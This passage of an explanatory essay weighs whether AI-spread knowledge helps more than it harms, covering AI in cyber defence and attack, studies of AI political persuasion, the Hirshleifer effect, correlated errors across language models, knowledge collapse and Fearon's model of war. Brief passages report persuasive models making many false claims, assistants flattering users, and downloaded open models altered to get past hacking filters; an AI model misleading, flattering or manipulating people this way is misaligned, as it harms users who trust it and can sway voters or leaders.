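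These attackers exploited only old weaknesses, including leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. The NCSC argues in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that good security practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. Similarly, ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the agency's annual review found 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

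Defenders mostly know what to do, but many haven't done it, which suggests that ignorance isn't the main problem. A hospital manager who puts off replacing an old system usually knows it is old, but the replacement costs money this year and an attack may never come.

AI makes that neglect more dangerous because it lets attackers check every system. Suppose an organisation has 200 systems connected to the internet, each with a 1% chance of an unrepaired weakness. An attacker who has time to check 20 of them has about an 18% chance of finding a weakness (1 − 0.99²⁰). If AI lets the attacker check all 200, the chance rises to about 87%, although no system has become weaker. If the organisation then uses AI to cut the chance of a weakness in each system to 0.1%, the attacker's chance falls back to about 18%. This example uses invented numbers and treats the systems as independent, but it shows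 why equal tools can produce very different results for careful and careless organisations. The NCSC expects the gap between them to widen, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

### A head start for defenders

Attackers and defenders don't have to get the tools at the same time. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

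How much this helped depends partly on what the model was good at. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. The difference matters because a company that finds a flaw before anyone else can repair it quietly. Once a flaw is public, the ability to exploit it quickly mostly helps attackers who act before customers install the repair. Exploiting flaws also helps defenders see which ones are dangerous, so they can repair those first.

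The head start was short. In June, Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions. Filters on the public version detect hacking requests and pass them to a weaker model. By September, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, which the UK AI Security Institute later found to be far better than Mythos Preview at identifying routes into a network. Filters keep most people from using these models' hacking abilities freely, but they don't work on an open model that someone has downloaded and altered.

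Defenders have used AI to good effect in places. Britain's Project DROMOS found hundreds of possible flaws in government code during its pilot, techUK reports. In the autumn of 2026, researchers using AI discovered two critical flaws in a programming language that runs on about 70% of the world's websites, and governments and companies rushed to install the repairs, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Installing repairs is the weak point in the defence, because AI can find a flaw in an afternoon, but thousands of separate organisations still have to shut systems down, test the repair and risk breaking something.

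Attackers can also be more careless than defenders. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. If an attacker's AI crashes a hospital's computers, he may have got what he wanted, but it's a disaster if the hospital's own AI crashes them. The NCSC expects AI-run defence to become the best answer eventually, but wants organisations to get basic security right while it matures. It now advises them to deal with weaknesses within hours instead of days.

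### Changing people's minds

LeCun's example was propaganda, which he expects people's AI assistants to filter out like spam. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, provides the best evidence on the AI persuasion such a filter would face. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to take one side.

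Tailoring the AI's message to each person's character, a method many people had feared, added less than a percentage point to its persuasive effect on average. Extra training for persuasiveness made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the AI moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed to begin with.

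The same methods made the models less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive set-up made more than 20 checkable claims in a typical conversation, and roughly three in ten were wrong. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more convincing. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to make so many claims runs out of true ones.

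Persuasive AI is harder to filter out than spam, because spam is usually easy to recognise, while a persuasive AI looks like a well-informed person. Facts also made AI good at talking people out of conspiracy theories, and an assistant that blocked every message full of political evidence would leave its user knowing less.

An assistant could instead check the claims. If six of the 20 claims in a conversation are false, an assistant that catches 90% of false claims will usually miss at most one. That would be an achievement, and LeCun may be right that it will become routine. But a propagandist could switch to true claims that all favour one side. The assistant would then have to decide which omissions matter and supply the missing facts.

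The assistant itself might also be the persuader, and then nothing would filter what it tells users, who chose it and trust it. People in the experiments on flattery preferred the AI that took their side, so they may not choose an assistant that argues with them. LeCun's remedy of releasing AI openly would give people more assistants to choose from, but it would also help persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model that could run on an ordinary computer until it was about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

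The participants were paid to hold a conversation. Most people won't spend ten minutes discussing tax policy with a stranger's chatbot, which may protect voters for now but also keeps accurate corrections from reaching them. The effect also faded, with about two-fifths of it remaining after a month.

### What tips the balance

Three conditions explain much of the difference between these fields:

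| | Biology | Computer security | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast can defenders act? | Months or longer for a new vaccine, but a DNA seller can refuse an order at once | Hours for a careful organisation, years for a neglected one | Minutes, if someone checks the claims |
| Can anyone undo the damage? | Not the deaths | Often, with backups, but stolen data stays stolen | Opinions can shift back, but an election result usually stands until the next one |
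| Who gets the tool first? | AI companies and the people they approve | Selected defenders, and then everyone within months | Anyone who can train a small open model |

The speed of repair probably matters most in computer security. LeCun's rule could hold for organisations that keep their systems up to date, while AI makes things worse for those that don't. A head start of a few months is valuable to a bank that can repair its software in a week.

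The same few months would help much less against an engineered disease, because defenders might need longer than that just to test a vaccine. Keeping the most dangerous help away from attackers therefore matters more in biology than in the other two fields, and releasing a model openly is riskier there because nobody can recall it. METR's writer makes a similar point about trials. A company that finds a danger after release can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls, but not on copies people have already downloaded.

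Persuasion is the hardest of the three to judge because people disagree about what counts as an attack. Campaigners who flood voters with one-sided facts may think they are informing them. AI makes both honest and dishonest arguments easier to produce, and which of them gains more depends heavily on whether the assistants people choose will tell them things they would rather not hear.

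## When better-informed people do worse together

Better-informed people can leave one another worse off even when they mean no harm. The last of the four steps is whether everyone's choices add up to a good result. Small trials of AI advice can hardly test this, so theory is more useful here. The theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker assumes that nobody else acts differently because she has it. Economists and political scientists have worked out what can happen when other people do respond.

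### News that comes too early

Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 100. They know that hail will destroy one of the two crops this year, and each crop is equally likely to be hit. Suppose too that a farmer's well-being is the square root of her wealth, so that money matters more to her the less she has. If they agree in advance to share the surviving crop equally, each ends up with 50 and a well-being of about 7.1.

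Now suppose a perfect AI forecast tells both farmers which farm the hail will hit before they make the agreement. The lucky farmer then has no reason to share. She keeps her 100, which is worth 10 to her, and her neighbour has nothing. Before the forecast, each had an even chance of being the lucky one, so each could expect 5. This is less than each could expect from sharing, so the forecast made both worse off in expectation, even though it was free and correct. Each should be willing to give up to 25 of her 50 to prevent the forecast, because a certain 25 is also worth 5.

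News of a loss can leave people worse off if it arrives before they have insured, because nobody can insure against a loss that has already been announced. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that a community of cautious people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to tell them such news before they trade.

Each farmer would still want to hear the forecast in secret. If she learned she would lose her crop, she would make the agreement and have 50. If she learned her crop was safe, she would refuse and have 100. On average that is worth about 8.5 to her, more than the 7.1 she gets if neither farmer knows. So each has a reason to seek out the forecast, but if both get it, the average value to each falls to 5, much as both players in a prisoner's dilemma lose by defecting.

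In this example, more accurate forecasts do more harm. After a forecast that is right 75% of the time, the farmers can still insure each other, but on terms that reflect the new odds. The farmer who will probably keep her crop gets 75 whatever happens and the other gets 25, so before the forecast each has an expected utility of about 6.8. With a forecast that is right 90% of the time, this falls to about 6.3.

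The forecast does the farmers no harm if it arrives after they have signed the agreement. It can also help them if they can act on it. Hirshleifer found that public information has value when it leads people to change what they produce. If a warning lets the unlucky farmer harvest early and save at least 17 of her 100, both farmers gain from the forecast even though it ends their insurance. The monsoon forecast likewise helped farmers in Telangana, who could use it to change what they planted.

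Medical predictions may do good or harm, depending partly on whether the illness can be prevented. An AI that tells a woman of 30 she will probably have a stroke at 50 helps her greatly if she can lower her blood pressure. If it predicts an incurable disease, she may gain little except time to plan, and she may find it hard to buy life insurance once the insurer has seen the prediction. A law against using such predictions only partly solves this, because people who know they are healthy may then stop buying cover, which raises the price for everyone else.

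Hirshleifer also thought that people would spend too much on finding things out before others do. Someone who learns privately that a crop will fail can profit by selling it at the old price, but the buyers lose what the seller gains, and no extra corn is produced. His example is a horse race that costs $100 to run and gives breeders information worth $5. Several owners may still pay for it together, because each is convinced that his own horse is faster and expects to win money from the others. Traders who buy AI to read company reports a second faster than their rivals are probably in a similar position. But someone who has placed a bet also has reason to publish what he knows, so that prices move his way, and the published news may help producers.

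### One adviser for everybody

Insurance depends on people being ignorant of the same thing, but voting depends on them making different mistakes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what we now call the jury theorem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) states it in modern form. If independent advisers are each right more often than chance, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows.

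For example, suppose that 101 people vote on a question with a right and a wrong answer, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because 51 or more of them are very unlikely to be wrong at once. If they all instead follow one AI that is right 80% of the time, each voter becomes more accurate. But they now all make the same errors, so the majority is also right only 80% of the time and is wrong about ten times as often as before.

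It doesn't take all 101 of them to do this:

| Voters who follow the AI | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 40 or more | 80% |

If 20 voters follow the AI and it is wrong, 51 of the other 81 have to vote correctly for the majority to be right. That is 63% of them, and each is right only 60% of the time, so they usually fall short.

However, the comparison makes voters look better than they are. If each of them were right only 52% of the time, the majority would be right about 66% of the time, and they would all do better to follow the AI. If each were right 45% of the time, the majority would be right only about 16% of the time. Bryan Caplan thinks that voters really are right less than half the time on subjects like foreign trade, where their mistakes lean the same way. Voters also shared newspapers, parties and prejudices long before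 chatbots existed, so their judgments were not fully independent to begin with. The jury theorem therefore gives us a reason to worry about one AI advising everybody, but it doesn't show that elections would get worse.

One remedy is for people to use different AIs, which is partly why LeCun wants many open models instead of a few proprietary ones, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. So far they often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority of the 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but a user couldn't have told which one.

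*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors if they share a developer or an architecture, and also if they are more accurate. Progress may therefore not solve the problem of shared errors, because although better models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones may be common to all of them.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, they will both be off by half, although neither has made a mistake. But the best model's Brier score was 0.161, compared with 0.084 for the site's human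 crowd (lower is better), so the models also made many real mistakes that they could have in common.

Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. Suppose a woman consults three independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time. All three are right in 51.2% of cases and wrong in 0.8%, so when they agree, they are right more than 98% of the time. If the three are one model under different names, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. She can't tell from their matching answers whether they are independent. But Sasahara and colleagues point out that disagreement is often harmless. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, even though at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time.

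It is much less clear whether AI has made people's errors more alike. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the forecasts the models would have given, but no more than you would expect from people learning the truth over time. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are skilled forecasters who are less likely than most people to copy a chatbot. Even before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to err on the same kinds of question as the models do now. That comparison covered only five categories, but it suggests that the models may have learned some of their mistakes from people. If so, following the models would change less than the example of the 101 voters implies.

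The evidence is firmer in narrower settings. When people consulted an AI about details in films, they mostly adopted its wrong answers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT produced work much more alike than other people's. But similar essays don't imply similar votes, and nobody has yet shown that AI has made an electorate more uniform.

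### Running down what everyone knows

Acemoglu and colleagues focus mainly on a slower process. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how bonds work or what causes a disease, from knowledge of a particular case, such as when you plan to retire or what your symptoms are. You need both to decide well. In their model, knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge, just as an accurate list of symptoms is useless to someone who knows no medicine.

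People usually gain both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a strange bug fixes her own system, and if she writes up the solution on a public site, thousands of others learn something too. But she investigates mainly to fix her own system, because she gets almost nothing for helping others. If an AI fixes the bug for her, she has little reason to investigate, so she never writes up the solution.

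At any given moment, the AI makes each person in the model better off, as we would expect from the value-of-information theorem. But general knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it, and as it shrinks over time, everyone's decisions get worse, however good the AI's advice about their own case. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives a simplified version in which 10% of general knowledge goes out of date each year and people's efforts add 10 units a year. The stock settles at 100 units, where gains and losses balance. If AI leads people to halve their efforts, the stock gradually falls to 50.

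In the full model, general knowledge can fall to zero, because people with less of it gain less from studying their own cases and so make even less effort. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. A more accurate AI makes collapse more likely, and beyond some point extra accuracy leaves people worse off in the long run.

In the model, total collapse happens only if effort is very sensitive to reward. When little knowledge is left, a 1% fall in the reward for effort has to reduce effort by more than 4%, so halving the reward would reduce effort by about 94% or more. Some people may respond that strongly when deciding whether to learn the tax code, but doctors have professional duties, and hobbyists study things because they enjoy it. Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has measured how strongly people respond. If people respond less, the model still predicts that general knowledge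 will decline, but not that it will disappear.

The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, people also read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT handles well. Both declines fit the model's first stage. But programmers may be having the same discussions in private chats, or using the time they save to solve harder problems, and we can't tell which from the number of questions.

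The basic version also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is hard to accept when AI already helps scientists design new proteins, as Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say. In an extension where AI generates some general knowledge, that part survives a collapse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so no older people pass on what they know to the young, and argues that including them would change its results about when knowledge is stable.

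Widespread use of AI can also leave people worse off by making the AI itself worse. Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose accuracy and variety, which researchers call model collapse. Baumann, Akçay and colleagues argue in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) that this creates a social dilemma: each person gains by using AI for a task, but if nearly everybody does, there is too little new human work to train on and the AI gets worse for everyone. The size of the harm depends on how severe the collapse is and how strong people's reasons are for doing the task without AI.

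These models are more useful as warnings about a mechanism than as forecasts. But they describe a harm that no trial in this field could have detected, because someone who gets a good answer today doesn't notice that nobody posted a write-up.

### Whether AI advisers would make wars less deadly

War is the largest case of people doing badly together. In his a16z essay, Marc Andreessen predicts that AI will dramatically reduce wartime deaths. He argues that leaders make terrible decisions in war because they are under pressure and have little information, and that AI advisers will help commanders and politicians make fewer errors.

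The political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen at all. War destroys lives and money, so both sides could do better by agreeing to the likely result without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) presents this as a simple model. Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute something worth 100, A would win a war 60% of the time, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 by fighting. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. B does better than that whenever a deal gives A less than 70, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

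Suppose A wrongly believes it would win 90% of the time. It expects 80 from fighting and refuses anything less, but B won't give it more than 70. No deal is acceptable to both, so they fight. In this case Andreessen would be right, because an adviser who convinced A's leaders of the true odds would prevent the war.

Not knowing how determined the other side is can have the same effect, even when both sides agree on their chances of winning. Suppose A knows that it has a 60% chance of winning but doesn't know whether war would cost B 2 or 30, which are equally likely. B would concede up to 62 in the first case and up to 90 in the second. A can safely demand 62. If it demands 90, it has an even chance of getting 90 and an even chance of a war worth 50 to A, for an average of 70. A rational government will take the gamble, which leads to war half the time. If A knew B's costs, it could demand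 the most that B would concede and avoid war.

A country can't prove its determination to a rival just by declaring it, because a weak country would gain by making the same claim. Fearon describes how German leaders in July 1914 dismissed Russia's warnings that it would defend Serbia because they expected some bluster. Revealing the truth can also be dangerous. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It couldn't explain its estimate to the Russians without giving away the plan that made victory possible.

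AI might sometimes help governments judge a rival's military strength. An AI adviser that studied Japan's army from public records might have warned the Tsar how strong it was without Japan's help. But governments would also use AI to hide their strengths and bluff more convincingly, and an adviser that flatters its user is especially dangerous when a leader wants to hear that he would win a war.

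Another problem with Andreessen's claim is that less destructive wars are easier to start. In the first example, the range of acceptable deals is 20 wide, the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting, so A could overestimate its chances by nearly 20 percentage points and a deal would still be possible. If AI halves both sides' losses, the range shrinks to between 55 and 65, and an overestimate of more than 10 points rules out any agreement. Better advice might make leaders' estimates accurate enough to compensate. Andreessen considers only how deadly each war is, but total deaths also depend on how many wars there are.

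Sometimes the two sides understand everything and fight anyway. Suppose countries A and B both want a prize worth 100 a year for two years. A war now would settle who gets it in both years, and fighting costs each side 10. A has a 30% chance of winning this year but will have a 90% chance next year. If B attacks now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus 10, or 130. If it keeps the peace, the most A can give it this year is the whole 100. Next year B could expect only 10% of 100, minus 10, or nothing, from fighting, so A will take everything. B expects 130 from war and at most 100 from peace, so it attacks.

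Both would prefer a deal that gave B 70 in each year. B would have 140 instead of 130, and A would have 60 instead of the 50 it can expect from war. But A will have every reason to break the deal next year, and nobody can make it keep its word. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and argues that it causes preventive wars, in which a declining power attacks a rising one. He argues that these wars happen partly because the two sides agree about their relative power. B would have had no reason to attack if it hadn't foreseen A's rise, so an AI that predicted the shift accurately would cause this war.

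Powell (2006) argues that wars over things nobody can divide are also due to commitment problems. Two princes can't each have half a throne, but they could toss a coin for it if each trusted the other to accept the result. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's model to the race for AI more capable than people. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk that one country will attack a rival before the rival develops such AI.

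### Knowing how to write better rules

A defender of LeCun can answer that these are failures of institutions, and that people design better institutions when they understand more. A diplomat, for example, could use the knowledge in Fearon's paper. *The puzzle of war*, an introduction to Fearon's model, concludes that peace depends partly on better institutions and on constraints on leaders.

The answer is quite convincing for the two farmers. If they understand the Hirshleifer effect, they can sign their agreement in winter, before anyone can forecast the hail, when both gain from it. A court will then enforce it. If they wait until the forecast is out, the farmer it favors can understand the theory perfectly and still refuse. People agree on better rules much more easily before they know who will lose by them, and AI that forecasts further ahead may leave them less time to do so.

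The main obstacle to improving shared knowledge is funding. Acemoglu and colleagues found that better ways of pooling what people learn always make everyone in their model better off, whereas limits on AI do so only under some conditions. Their model can also justify a far more drastic policy, which a summary by the MIT Stone Center describes as a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personal recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider that politically infeasible and prefer stronger systems for collecting knowledge that people have checked. A government could pay for these systems as it pays for libraries. It could also favour specialised AIs over a single general one. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, found that replacing local systems, each trained on its own subject or community, with one global system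 makes learning worse on at least one subject.

Countries have no court to enforce their agreements, but Fearon points out that a rising power may gain by giving up some of its future strength, and that European states used to do something like this when they compensated one another for territorial gains. In the two-year example, suppose A gives B a fortress, so that A's chance of winning a war next year rises only to 50%. B could then expect 40 from fighting next year, so A would have to leave it at least that much. A can offer B a little over 90 this year and 40 next year, which beats the 130 B could expect from war. A keeps almost 70, compared with the 50 it could expect if B attacked.

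A good adviser might well find a bargain like that when angry ministers would not. The bargain works because B can see the fortress change hands and A can't easily take it back. A promise to give up a lead in AI would be much harder to believe, because a country could hand over every copy of the AI its rival knew about and keep another.
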